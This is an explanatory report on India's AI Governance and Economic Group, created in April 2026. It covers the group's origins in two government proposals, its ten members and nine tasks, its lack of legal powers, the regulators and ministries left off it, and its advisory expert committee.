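# India's AI Governance and Economic Group: membership, mandate and record since April 2026

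## How India governed AI before April 2026, and the two proposals for a central body

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is the Indian government's inter-ministerial body for artificial intelligence policy. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created it on 13 April 2026 by office memorandum, which is a written order internal to government and not a statute. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the ten-seat group, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises it. Its tasks include coordinating AI rules across ministries and preparing for AI's effects on jobs. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin for privacy professionals, describes it as India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government.

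MeitY built the group from two proposals published less than three months apart. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025; "the Guidelines"), a non-binding framework that MeitY commissioned, proposed an "AI Governance Group" to get the many government bodies to apply their rules to AI consistently. The Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* (January 2026), a chapter of the finance ministry's yearly report on the economy, proposed an "AI Economic Council" to control how fast AI spread through a country with a great many workers to employ.

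### Many authorities and no AI statute

India had no AI-specific law in April 2026. It still had none in late October, when Vaishnaw said AI's risks now warranted one, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Ministries and regulators instead applied general laws, each within its own field.

An annex to the Guidelines lists common AI harms and the general laws that may apply to them. A person who impersonates someone with a deepfake (a fabricated video or recording that passes for real) can face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code of 2023. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers companies that train models on people's data without their consent, although it still lacked implementing rules when the Guidelines appeared. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers misleading advertising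 about AI products. Some of the coverage looks limited. For hiring software that discriminates, the annex lists four statutes, on disability, transgender persons, wages and caste atrocities, which offer little help to an applicant whose complaint falls outside those subjects.

Sectoral regulators, which each oversee one industry, had added their own rules and guidance. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises banks, had issued a cybersecurity framework in 2016 and digital lending guidelines in 2022. In August 2025 an RBI committee proposed that financial firms adopt board-approved AI policies and report AI failures through a tiered system. The securities regulator consulted in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in its markets, and the Indian Council of Medical Research had ethical guidelines that call for bias audits and independent ethics review. The national computer emergency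 team, CERT-In, requires organisations across industries to report cyber incidents to it within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. Coverage was uneven. The Guidelines' overview of such measures, which is not exhaustive, includes banking, securities, insurance, medical research and telecoms, but not schools or farming.

Four institutions at the centre of government also had a hand in AI policy, or in the economic and security questions next to it:

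- MeitY is the lead ministry for AI. It promotes the technology as well as overseeing its regulation, and it runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of subsidised computing, shared data and training.
- NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank, and it leads on the national AI strategy.
- The Chief Economic Adviser is the finance ministry's senior economist, whose office writes the Economic Survey.
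- The National Security Council Secretariat is the permanent staff of the council that advises the prime minister on security.

No one in India had the job of settling questions that crossed these boundaries. The committee behind the Guidelines noted that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies and that existing regulators had limited capacity. It also found that some existing laws fit AI badly. The Information Technology Act gives an "intermediary" immunity for unlawful third-party content that it does not modify, and it defines the term broadly enough to include both telecom operators and cyber cafes. Chatbots compose their own answers, so the committee thought the immunity probably did not cover many such systems, but it was not certain and asked for an amendment.

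As another example, the committee wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. Such a review needs people who know the health statute and people who know the software, and in India they mostly work for different ministries.

### The Guidelines and the proposed AI Governance Group

The Guidelines took about two years to produce. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and a sub-committee of that group wrote a draft. MeitY put the draft out for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. Its ten other members included officials from MeitY and the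 telecommunications department, two fellows of NITI Aayog, a technology lawyer, a Microsoft researcher and a co-founder of the software-industry think tank iSPIRT. None of the eleven had a listed post in the finance or labour ministries, which may help explain why the text has little on employment.

The Guidelines came out on 5 November 2025, though press accounts disagree about the date. The government's Press Information Bureau announced that day that the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, had unveiled them, in a release that linked to the full text (*MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission*, 2025). The text fits that date, since its figures on computing run to 31 August 2025 and it treats the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 as still to come.

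The later date seems to come from a government backgrounder of 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which describes the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". Asianet Newsable's *India's AI Governance Guidelines to Foster Safe, Trusted Innovation* (2026) also presented them as new in the days before the summit. But the backgrounder summarises the November framework, with the same four parts and seven principles. Only the surrounding statistics are newer. The backgrounder lists more than 9,500 datasets on the government's AI data platform, compared with 1,500 in the November text.

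The four parts are a set of principles, a set of recommendations, an action plan with short, medium and long-term steps, and practical advice for companies and regulators. The committee took its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from the RBI committee's report of August 2025 and widened them from finance to every sector:

- Trust is the Foundation: people will not take up AI at scale unless they trust the technology, the firms that build it and the institutions that supervise it.
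- People First: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, least of all against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: responsibility should depend on what each firm does, how much harm it could cause and what care it owes.
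- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get an explanation of how a system works, to the extent that this is technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

Most governments could accept six of these without much argument. The exception is Innovation over Restraint, under which regulators should favour innovation when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with a new technology. The principle does not allow firms to ignore known harms.

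The committee recommended that India regulate the applications of AI through the relevant sectoral regulators, and not regulate the underlying technology. It concluded that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". It wanted firms to begin with voluntary commitments, some of which regulators could make binding as the industry matured. It also advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they deemed them necessary. The committee favoured what the government calls a techno-legal approach, which means enforcing rules partly through technical tools, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated images. MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said at the launch, "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible." The government has since taken this approach to deepfakes. According to the Press Information Bureau backgrounder,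 it amended its existing internet rules in 2026 to cover AI-generated content and speed up takedowns.

By December 2025 the government was denying that the framework left companies free to do as they liked. It said in a release that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). This overstates the Guidelines' effect, because they have no legal force. Only a regulator acting under its own statute could ban a risky system or set conditions on it, and the same release confirmed that sectoral regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

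With so much resting on regulators, coordination between them became the weak point, and this is where the AI Governance Group came in. The committee asked for a "small, permanent and effective" inter-agency body with the Principal Scientific Adviser in the chair. Its suggested members were:

| Type of body | Suggested for the AI Governance Group |
|---|---|
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
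| Regulators and similar bodies | The telecom regulator, the competition commission, the data protection board, and others "such as" the RBI, the securities regulator, the medical research council and the university grants commission |
| Advisory bodies | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser |

The committee named fourteen institutions, which is a lot for a small body, and called the list illustrative. Half of them regulate an industry, a profession or a field of law, so the people who would have to apply a common policy would have helped to write it.

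The committee suggested five functions for the group. It would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and it would review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms answer for breaches of Indian law. It would also oversee national initiatives on AI governance, promote the beneficial use of AI in key sectors, and study new risks, gaps in regulation and the need for legal amendments. Its first assignments would include examining how to authenticate content in response to deepfakes and whether data protection law needed changing to deal with AI training. The TPEC would brief the group, and the AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing and research, would supply risk assessments. The action plan listed creating the group as the first short-term step, with amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws only in the long term.

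None of the five functions concerns employment. The Guidelines mention jobs mostly as a benefit, arguing that wide adoption should raise productivity, which can drive growth and create work. They list research on the effects on labour as one of several forecasting topics for the AI Safety Institute.

### The Economic Survey and the proposed AI Economic Council

The finance ministry's economists were less sure that adopting AI would create jobs. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, tabled their 2025-26 Economic Survey in Parliament on 29 January 2026, according to *Economic Survey 2025-26*, Bhanote's (2026) summary for the institute PRS Legislative Research. Much of the survey's fourteenth chapter is about what India should build. Because India is short of capital, computing power, electricity and water, the economists advised against racing to train the largest models and favoured small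 models for particular uses in fields such as health and agriculture. Their case for a new council is in the chapter's separate discussion of labour.

It starts with the incentives of a single firm. AI raises what an extra unit of capital can produce compared with an extra worker, above all in white-collar services, so a firm that wants to cut costs has a reason to replace people in some tasks. The tasks most open to replacement are mostly in low-value services. This can benefit each firm but harm the country as a whole, because output rises but employment falls if firms shed workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. Advanced economies can use AI to make up for labour shortages and ageing populations, but India has abundant workers. Many of them work informally, without a written contract, social security or registration, so they have little protection if they lose their jobs.

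The economists wanted India to control the speed of AI adoption, not to keep AI out. They saw the policy question as "how to pace its diffusion" so that AI helps workers with their tasks (augmentation) more than it takes the tasks over (automation). They warned that delay could lock firms into low productivity, and they accepted that early studies from richer countries had found little disruption.

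The idea had been developing for at least a year. According to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat*, the edition published in early 2025 said that India's size and low income per head made AI's effect on its labour market more serious, and that governments would come under strong pressure to regulate if companies introduced AI carelessly. The Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, now had in mind an institution that could manage the pace of AI adoption.

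One of the chapter's concerns is that the information technology industry earns much of its money from clients abroad, who may soon need less of its work. An Indian council could try to influence how quickly Indian banks or hospitals automate, but it would have no say over an American insurer that replaces its Indian contractor with software. The chapter does not fully address this limit of pacing. For that part of the problem, the Economic Survey has to rely on its other remedies of education, new skills and a move into higher-value work.

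One of the most urgent jobs of the proposed AI Economic Council was to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption". It would work with private firms on a ten-year roadmap covering which kinds of job AI would affect, where in the country displacement would be worst, and how many jobs AI would automate or augment. The economists also wanted firms to report on their AI systems and register AI products so that the government could track the rate of deployment. The proposal also covered schools and universities. The chapter cites studies that link reliance on generative AI to weaker critical thinking, and it recommends that the council ensure AI does not come at the expense of human intelligence.

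The council was to follow five principles. "Human primacy and economic purpose" meant that every major AI deployment or policy proposal would have to show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit. "Labour-market sensitivity by design" meant assessing the effects on workers in advance and planning how to soften them. "Sequencing over speed" meant phasing adoption to match skills and institutions, and the council might get the power to sort AI uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". The other two principles gave skills policy as much weight as technology policy and called for strict ethical limits on practices such as surveillance and the monitoring of workers.

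The Economic Survey chapter sets the council an ambitious programme but names no chair or members and gives it no legal basis. It argues that India should build coordination first, capacity next and binding rules last, and that it should rely on existing sectoral regulators for oversight instead of a single AI law. Such a council could collect information and give advice from its first day, but it is hard to see how it could have made a private company wait.

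### Two aims in one body

Suppose an Indian bank wants to replace most of its call-centre staff with a chatbot. A governance group of the kind Ravindran's committee had in mind would care whether the bank followed the RBI's rules, protected customers' data and avoided mis-selling its products. If the bank did all of that, the group would have no further concerns. An economic council would care how many people would lose their jobs, in which towns, and what other work they could do. It might want the bank to start with a pilot even if the chatbot broke no law.

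The two sets of principles would also lead an official to different decisions. The Guidelines put responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal, and warn regulators against burdensome requirements. The Economic Survey puts sequencing ahead of speed and expects the promoters of a major deployment to show its benefits first. The two positions place the burden of proof on different people, but they don't flatly contradict each other, since someone who believes that mass displacement is likely will not think that other things are equal.

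The finance ministry's economists seem to have seen this as a reason for two bodies. They praised MeitY's planned governance group as a strong foundation for light, risk-based regulation, but described the council they proposed as "separate from the Governance Council". MeitY instead created one body, the AIGEG. Its April statement, quoted in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, said that the AIGEG "gives formal effect" to the recommendations of both documents. The AIGEG does have many of the tasks they recommended, but MeitY did not keep the two bodies separate.

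The founding order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), combines the two proposals. It contains nine terms of reference, the tasks it assigns to the group. The first five are the functions of the proposed AI Governance Group, in the same order and almost the same words. The sixth, on India's overall position and strategy, comes from the sentence in which the committee introduced that group. The last three, on a deployment roadmap, the sorting of AI uses and the effects on workers, come from the plan for the AI Economic Council. MeitY also combined the names, adding "and Economic" to "AI Governance Group".

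The regulators whom Ravindran's committee had suggested as members have no seats on the group, though IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, says that they keep their roles in their own domains. The order also omits the proposed requirement that every major deployment show a net benefit, and the proposed ethical limits on surveillance and worker monitoring. MeitY gave the group no rule for choosing between the two proposals' aims when they conflict. If a use of AI is lawful and profitable but likely to put many people out of work, the group's ten members have instructions both to promote beneficial deployment and to consider whether to defer that use.

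## Who sits on the group, what it is told to do and what powers it has

MeitY set up the AIGEG in a short office memorandum dated 13 April 2026, and the government announced it three days later. A deputy secretary, a mid-level civil servant, signed the memorandum, which consists of a list of members, a list of tasks and a line recording the minister's approval. Most of the criticism since then has been about who is not a member.

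### The ten seats

Nine of the ten seats belong to particular posts, so each passes to the next person in that post. The tenth goes to a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, but MeitY did not specify the representative's rank.

- **Minister of Electronics and Information Technology (chair).** Ashwini Vaishnaw also runs the ministries of railways and of information and broadcasting, as Rediff noted. He therefore has direct authority over an employer of more than a million people and over media policy, as well as over MeitY.
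- **Minister of State for Electronics and Information Technology (vice-chair).** Jitin Prasada is a junior minister who holds the same rank in the commerce and industry ministry. That ministry's industry department set up a committee in 2025 on copyright and AI training.
- **Principal Scientific Adviser.** This office advises the government on science and has worked on AI governance since 2023.
- **Chief Economic Adviser.** This office made the case for an AI Economic Council, and it knows the research on AI and employment.
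- **Chief executive of NITI Aayog.** The think tank leads on the national AI strategy and deals regularly with state governments.
- **Secretary, Department of Telecommunications.** The department licenses the networks that carry AI services.
- **Secretary, Department of Economic Affairs.** This part of the finance ministry prepares the national budget.
- **Secretary, Department of Science and Technology.** The department funds research.
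- **Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.** This member can bring in intelligence on security threats that other departments may not see.
- **Secretary, MeitY (member convener).** In an Indian government committee the convener usually calls the meetings and circulates the agenda.

MeitY has three of the ten seats, and its secretary also chairs the expert committee. The finance ministry has two, held by the Chief Economic Adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs. The two ministries that published the original proposals therefore hold half the seats.

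Ravindran's committee had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair the group. A cabinet minister has more power, which is useful in some ways, since Vaishnaw can take proposals to the cabinet and have MeitY turn advice into rules. But a scientific adviser would probably have been more independent in some of the disputes the group should help settle. MeitY subsidises Indian AI companies and wants them to grow, so a department that wanted to restrict some use of AI would have to argue its case before the minister responsible for promoting the industry.

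Apart from the two ministers, the members are civil servants and appointed advisers, who can explain their departments' views but cannot commit their ministers. Under the central government's Transaction of Business Rules, a dispute that ministers cannot settle between themselves can go to the cabinet. If MeitY and the finance ministry disagreed about automation in banks, for example, the group could narrow the disagreement but could not overrule the finance minister.

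### The nine tasks

| | Task, in plain words | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinate AI policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators, and oversee issues that cross sectors | Guidelines |
| 2 | Review existing arrangements and issue guidelines so that firms answer for breaches of Indian law | Guidelines |
| 3 | Oversee national initiatives on AI governance, public and private | Guidelines |
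| 4 | Promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses of AI in key sectors | Guidelines |
| 5 | Study new risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws | Guidelines |
| 6 | Develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance | Guidelines |
| 7 | Draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment with industry and others, covering which jobs it affects, where, and how far it automates or augments them | Economic Survey |
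| 8 | Sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to the state of data, skills, law and the capacity of the labour market to adjust | Economic Survey |
| 9 | Assess the effects on workers in advance, and plan how to soften them and help people move to other work | Economic Survey |

MeitY edited the three tasks from the finance ministry's Economic Survey more heavily than the six from the Guidelines, and most of the edits soften them. The Survey said the roadmap should show where "displacement will be most concentrated". MeitY changed this to the "geographical concentration of impacts", which could equally mean benefits. The Survey also listed four features of India's labour market that policy had to take into account: informality, uneven skills, regional differences and limited safety nets. MeitY omitted the last.

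MeitY's biggest omission is the instruction to calibrate the pace of AI adoption. The AIGEG has to study job losses and plan for them, but it has no express instruction to slow anything down. The "defer" category comes closest to one. MeitY also left out a smaller suggestion from the same chapter, that the governance body and the AI Safety Institute work out protections for whistle-blowers inside AI companies.

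MeitY strengthened the economists' proposal in one respect. The economists wrote only that their council "may be empowered" to classify uses of AI, and MeitY made classification a definite task. MeitY did not say what follows from a classification, so a company whose product is classified as "defer" has no evident duty to stop selling it.

None of the nine tasks has a deadline. At least five should eventually produce something outsiders can read, namely guidelines, a national strategy, a roadmap, a classification and a labour market assessment. MeitY did not require the group to publish any of these.

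### An administrative body without a statute

An office memorandum can tell civil servants what to do, but it cannot by itself create legal duties for companies or citizens. In this one, MeitY cited only its minister's approval, and no Act, rule or cabinet decision. MeitY could therefore issue another memorandum to change the group's membership, rewrite its tasks or dissolve the group without asking Parliament.

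This is consistent with what the government told Parliament in December 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau, Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that the Guidelines relied on existing laws and did not introduce new statutory mechanisms such as audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

MeitY also gave the group very little administrative machinery. The memorandum contains:

- no budget or secretariat
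- no schedule of meetings, quorum or voting rule
- no duty to report to Parliament, the cabinet or the public
- no power to bind a regulator or to demand information from a company
- no term of office, although the Guidelines had asked for a permanent body

The missing duty to report seems to me more serious than the lack of a voting rule or staff of its own, because without it nobody outside government can easily tell whether the group is working. MeitY's secretary could lend the group as many of the ministry's staff as it needs. Committees of senior officials tend to work by agreement, so the lack of a voting rule may never cause trouble.

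Regulators get their powers from Acts of Parliament, and a ministry cannot transfer those powers by memorandum. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949, for instance, lets the RBI issue directions that banks must follow. The central government can sometimes instruct a regulator. Under the RBI Act, it may give the RBI directions in the public interest after consulting the governor, and under the SEBI Act, the securities regulator must follow the government's written directions on policy. Both powers belong to the central government, so the AIGEG could at most recommend using them.

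### What "issue guidelines" can compel

If the group issued a guideline that companies should test hiring software for caste bias before selling it, a company could ignore it without penalty. The group could not inspect the software, demand the test results, impose a fine or take the product off the market. If the software broke an existing law, a court or the responsible authority could act with or without the guideline.

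A guideline could still have an effect if a body with legal powers adopted it. MeitY can make binding rules under the Information Technology Act. Its rules on AI-generated content, in force since 20 February 2026, require online intermediaries to use technical measures against unlawful AI content. Platforms that neglect their duties lose their legal immunity for what users post, according to Outlook India. A sectoral regulator could likewise copy a guideline into its own binding rules. The Guidelines leave that choice to the regulator, which is supposed to pick the least burdensome instrument that works.

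The government can also attach conditions to things that companies want from it. In its discussion of data policy, the Economic Survey proposes tying access to government datasets, national AI programmes, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under special rules) and public contracts to compliance. MeitY is well placed to try this, since by August 2025 the IndiaAI Mission was offering more than 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised rates. A startup that depends on cheap computing would have a strong reason to follow the group's guidelines, but a large foreign developer with its own data centres would have much less reason unless it wanted government business.

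Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that unnamed senior officials initially expected the group to "push for" a single legal framework covering every AI company operating in India. They also expected it to steer most funding towards a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. The group can neither pass a law nor spend money, so it would have to persuade MeitY to draft a bill and other departments to redirect their budgets. MeitY's own consultation paper was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

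### The absent regulators

No sectoral regulator has a seat on the group, and MeitY left regulators off the memorandum's distribution list, which consists of the group's members and MeitY's own offices and files. Some early coverage gave the impression that regulators had joined. Bisht's *Centre Sets Up AI Governance Body To Align Policy Across Ministries* called the group the government's top decision-making group on AI policy and said it would bring together "key ministries, regulators and advisors under one framework". The confusion may come from the group's first task, which names regulators among the bodies whose policies it should coordinate.

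The membership is quite different from the one that the Guidelines suggested:

| | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Suggested and included | MeitY, Telecommunications, Science and Technology, Principal Scientific Adviser, NITI Aayog |
| Suggested but left out | Home Affairs, External Affairs, the telecom regulator, the competition commission, the data protection board, the RBI, the securities regulator, the medical research council, the university grants commission |
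| Added by MeitY | Chief Economic Adviser, Department of Economic Affairs, National Security Council Secretariat |

The additions are easy to explain, since the group needed economists once it took over the work of the proposed AI Economic Council, and the security secretariat can handle some of the matters the home ministry would have handled. The removal of all seven regulators and similar bodies is harder to explain, and MeitY gave no reason in the memorandum. In IAPP's bulletin, Shivangi Nadkarni called their exclusion a "notable gap" that had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was.

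If a bank, an insurer and a telecom company all use the same AI model to answer customers, and it starts giving false information about charges, three regulators may receive complaints and each may see only part of the problem. A body that coordinates across sectors should let them share what they know. The telecommunications department sits on the AIGEG and can speak about telecoms, but banks and insurers come mainly under the finance ministry's Department of Financial Services, which has no seat. Information about the bank's customers would have to pass from the RBI through at least one other office before it reached the group.

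IndiaAI's official reply is that regulators keep their own roles. That should reassure anyone who feared that the AIGEG would take over the RBI's work, but it does not answer Nadkarni's point about who takes part in making the policies that regulators will later have to apply.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving regulators out. A group of ten is easier to convene than a group of seventeen. Regulators also need some independence from ministers. The data protection board has to decide individual cases, perhaps including some against government bodies, and its members might look compromised if they regularly made policy under the electronics minister.

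India has put ministers and regulators on the same body before. The finance minister chairs the Financial Stability and Development Council, whose members include the RBI governor and the heads of the securities, insurance and pension regulators. The government created that council in 2010 without a statute, and the regulators kept their legal powers. A similar body for AI could have included the RBI without including the data protection board.

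Vaishnaw can presumably invite regulators to particular meetings, since the memorandum doesn't prohibit it. But they would have less influence than members, because the chair decides when to invite them and they may hear of a proposal only after the members have largely agreed on it.

### The absent ministries

The labour ministry is the most surprising absence. It administers central labour law and runs e-Shram, the national register of informal workers, and the last three of the group's nine tasks all concern jobs. The Chief Economic Adviser can analyse how AI might affect employment, but that office does not run programmes for people who lose their work. The Guidelines had not suggested including the labour ministry either, but they proposed a group with no tasks on employment, and MeitY added those tasks later.

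An opinion piece in ThePrint made a similar complaint about education. It argued that the ministry responsible for schools and universities needs a permanent seat, because AI will make whole curricula obsolete and a child who starts school now will enter a very different labour market in 2040. The Economic Survey supports this, since it called for skills policy to have the same standing as technology policy. The availability of skills is also one of the tests in the group's classification of AI uses, and the members will apply it without any ministry responsible for education or training.

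ThePrint's article also objected that industry and academia have no permanent seats. This seems a weaker complaint, because both have places on the expert committee and companies would have a conflict of interest on a body whose second task is to hold them to the law.

Three other ministries have a case for membership. The health ministry oversees a sector in which a faulty AI system can injure people, and the medical research council, which might have represented part of that sector, was also left out after being suggested as a member. The law ministry drafts government bills, and the group has to study whether laws need amending. The external affairs ministry conducts diplomacy, and the group has to oversee India's position on AI governance.

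State governments have no seats either, although the ninth task requires plans that account for regional variations. States run most government schools, hospitals and police forces, and would have to carry out much of any plan to retrain workers. NITI Aayog can pass on their views but does not represent them.

No workable committee could include every ministry that AI affects. The group could fill some of these gaps by inviting officials or setting up smaller working groups. There is still a strong case for adding the labour ministry, because a third of the group's mandate concerns labour.

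### The UN dialogue as a test of coordination

In July 2026 a minister from the external affairs ministry led India's delegation to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others to discuss international cooperation on AI. The minister presented India's position, which the AIGEG is tasked with overseeing, although the external affairs ministry has no seat on the group.

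This does not prove that coordination failed. Foreign ministries normally take the lead at the UN, and the Guidelines list external affairs among the ministries responsible for India's AI diplomacy. The group could have agreed a position beforehand and passed it to the diplomats. The Guidelines proposed something like this, with the expert committee briefing the group on India's diplomatic engagements. But they also proposed making the external affairs ministry a member, which would have put those who set India's position in the same meeting as those who negotiate on it.

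Prasada, the AIGEG's vice-chair, led India's delegation to a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, in the United States, that September, according to India Education Diary's *Union Minister of State Jitin Prasada participates in the G20 Innovation Ministers’* (2026). He could present the group's views there himself, whereas for the UN meeting someone had to pass them to another ministry. A position paper in the AIGEG's name would show that it had shaped what India said at either meeting, but none has been found.

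### The public record up to December 2026

Searches of the web and of news coverage up to early December 2026 turned up no report of an AIGEG meeting and no minutes, orders or guidelines in its name. The group may still have met. Inter-ministerial committees in India often meet without publicity, and MeitY did not require this one to announce its meetings or publish its decisions.

Two answers in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, offer a little indirect evidence. On 27 July 2026 Praniti Shinde, an opposition member, asked whether the government was coordinating with the RBI and other financial regulators to harmonise their oversight of AI. Pankaj Chaudhary, a junior finance minister, replied that the government had been "constantly engaging" with them. His reply, as given in TaxGuru's *Government Issues AI Governance Framework for Financial Sector* (2026), cites the RBI committee's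 report, the Guidelines, a cybersecurity advisory from CERT-In and regular meetings between the Indian Banks' Association and its members, but does not mention the AIGEG, whose first task is to coordinate policy across regulators.

The answer may have left out the AIGEG because it came from the Department of Financial Services, which is not on the group, and the officials who drafted it listed only their own work. Even so, the omission suggests that the AIGEG was not yet the obvious body to mention when someone asked about coordination.

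Prasada gave the other answer, also in July, to Manish Tewari, another opposition member. Tewari had asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries under the Information Technology Act and whether the government would write separate rules for systems that create original material. Prasada replied that each system's status depends on what it does, and that the government was still consulting on policy, legal and institutional questions, according to Outlook India. The report of his answer does not mention the group, although he is its vice-chair and its fifth task is to study gaps of this kind. The omission is weak evidence, since Tewari does not seem to have asked about the group.

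Members of Parliament can ask MeitY how often the group has met and what it has decided. Any citizen can request the group's minutes under the Right to Information Act of 2005, although the ministry may withhold some material on grounds such as national security.

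## The expert committee and the AI Safety Institute

Only two of the AIGEG's ten seats go to scientific posts, and neither post specialises in AI. The group relies for technical advice on the TPEC, which MeitY created by a separate memorandum on the same day, 13 April 2026, and announced on 18 April. The Guidelines had provided for a second source of advice, the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

### The six seats

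MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives the chair to the ministry's secretary, two seats to professors and three to industry bodies.

- **Secretary, MeitY (chair).** S. Krishnan, who wrote the foreword to the Guidelines, still held the post at the end of October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).
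- **Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras.** Ravindran heads the university's department of data science and AI, and chaired both the sub-committee that drafted the Guidelines and the committee that finished them. He also sat on the RBI committee whose seven principles the Guidelines borrowed, and chaired a government task force on cybersecurity for AI, as CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page from his research centre, records.
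- **Rajat Moona, IIT Gandhinagar.** The university's director is a computer scientist who used to run the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government research agency.
- **Nasscom.** This association represents software and services companies, including the outsourcing firms whose foreign earnings worried the finance ministry's economists.
- **Data Security Council of India (DSCI).** It works on data protection and cybersecurity. Nasscom set it up.
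- **Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT).** Its members make electronics and computer hardware.

The Guidelines had suggested a small group of experts from five fields and did not mention industry associations. MeitY's choices cover some of those fields much better than others:

| Field suggested in the Guidelines | Who could cover it on the TPEC |
|---|---|
| Research in frontier technologies | Ravindran, Moona |
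| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Ravindran, Moona |
| Law and public policy | No reserved seat, though Ravindran has long experience of policy |
| Public administration | The MeitY secretary |
| National security and law enforcement | No reserved seat, though DSCI knows cybersecurity |

MeitY did not say who would fill the industry seats. Nasscom could send a lawyer and DSCI a security researcher, which would close some of the gaps, but neither is required to.

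### The six tasks

The committee has to:

1. provide expertise to the group and help it work effectively
2. brief the group on matters of national importance in AI policy
3. advise on new and emerging AI capabilities
4. identify potential risks and gaps in regulation
5. track AI policy in other countries
6. advise on India's AI diplomacy

All six come from the Guidelines, where the last four were only the subjects of the briefings. MeitY even kept the old name, "AI Governance Group", in the memorandum for the body that the committee serves.

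The Guidelines predate the AIGEG's three tasks on jobs, and none of the TPEC's six tasks covers employment. The Chief Economic Adviser can fill part of that gap. But to decide whether schools should adopt software that marks exam papers, for example, the AIGEG would need to know how accurate the software is and what would happen to the people who now earn money from marking. The TPEC can advise on accuracy, but it has no instruction to study the effect on those people.

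In October 2026 a parliamentary committee was surprised to find that India had no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). The TPEC can still brief the group before a summit, but it has no such strategy to check its diplomatic advice against. The parliamentary committee also wanted a new coordination body, although the government had created one for AI six months earlier.

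### How a new capability would reach the group

Suppose a foreign company releases an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that can apply for farm subsidies on government websites. MeitY did not set a procedure for such a case, but the two memoranda suggest a likely route.

Someone on the committee would first have to notice the agent. Nasscom might hear of it early, since its members build products on foreign models, or one of the professors might read the developer's technical report. The committee would then want to know how often the agent makes mistakes and whether it works as well in Tamil as in English. The committee has no laboratory or budget of its own, so it would have to rely on the developer's figures, a member's research group or the AI Safety Institute.

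If the agent makes a false declaration on a farmer's form, the farmer, the developer or the company that sold the service might be legally responsible. The committee could tell the AIGEG that the law is unclear on this point and suggest a remedy, such as a rule that agents must identify themselves to government websites. The ministry called this "translating technical and policy issues into actionable insights" in its statement of 18 April, which appears in FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture* (2026).

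The AIGEG would then decide what to recommend. It might ask MeitY to change its rules, or ask the agriculture ministry, which has no seat on the group, to check applications more carefully for a while. The process has few steps, which helps when new models arrive every few months. But the MeitY secretary chairs the committee that writes the advice and convenes the group that receives it, so the secretary can influence both what a briefing contains and when the group discusses it.

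### The independence of the advice

The secretary's double role could cause problems because the committee will probably have to advise on MeitY's own projects, not only on foreign models. At the end of October 2026, Krishnan launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. DEPA is a data-sharing system that uses digital tokens to record people's consent. Ravindran's committee had thought it promising, but warned that privacy technology can make models perform worse and that DEPA has a limited role once a model is trained. It wanted the government to examine these trade-offs before adopting the system.

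If the AIGEG asked the TPEC how well DEPA was working, Krishnan would chair the assessment of a scheme he had launched. Ravindran knows the reservations about DEPA as well as anyone and could press them. But MeitY did not require the TPEC to publish its advice or record dissent, so the finance ministry's members of the AIGEG might never learn that the experts had disagreed.

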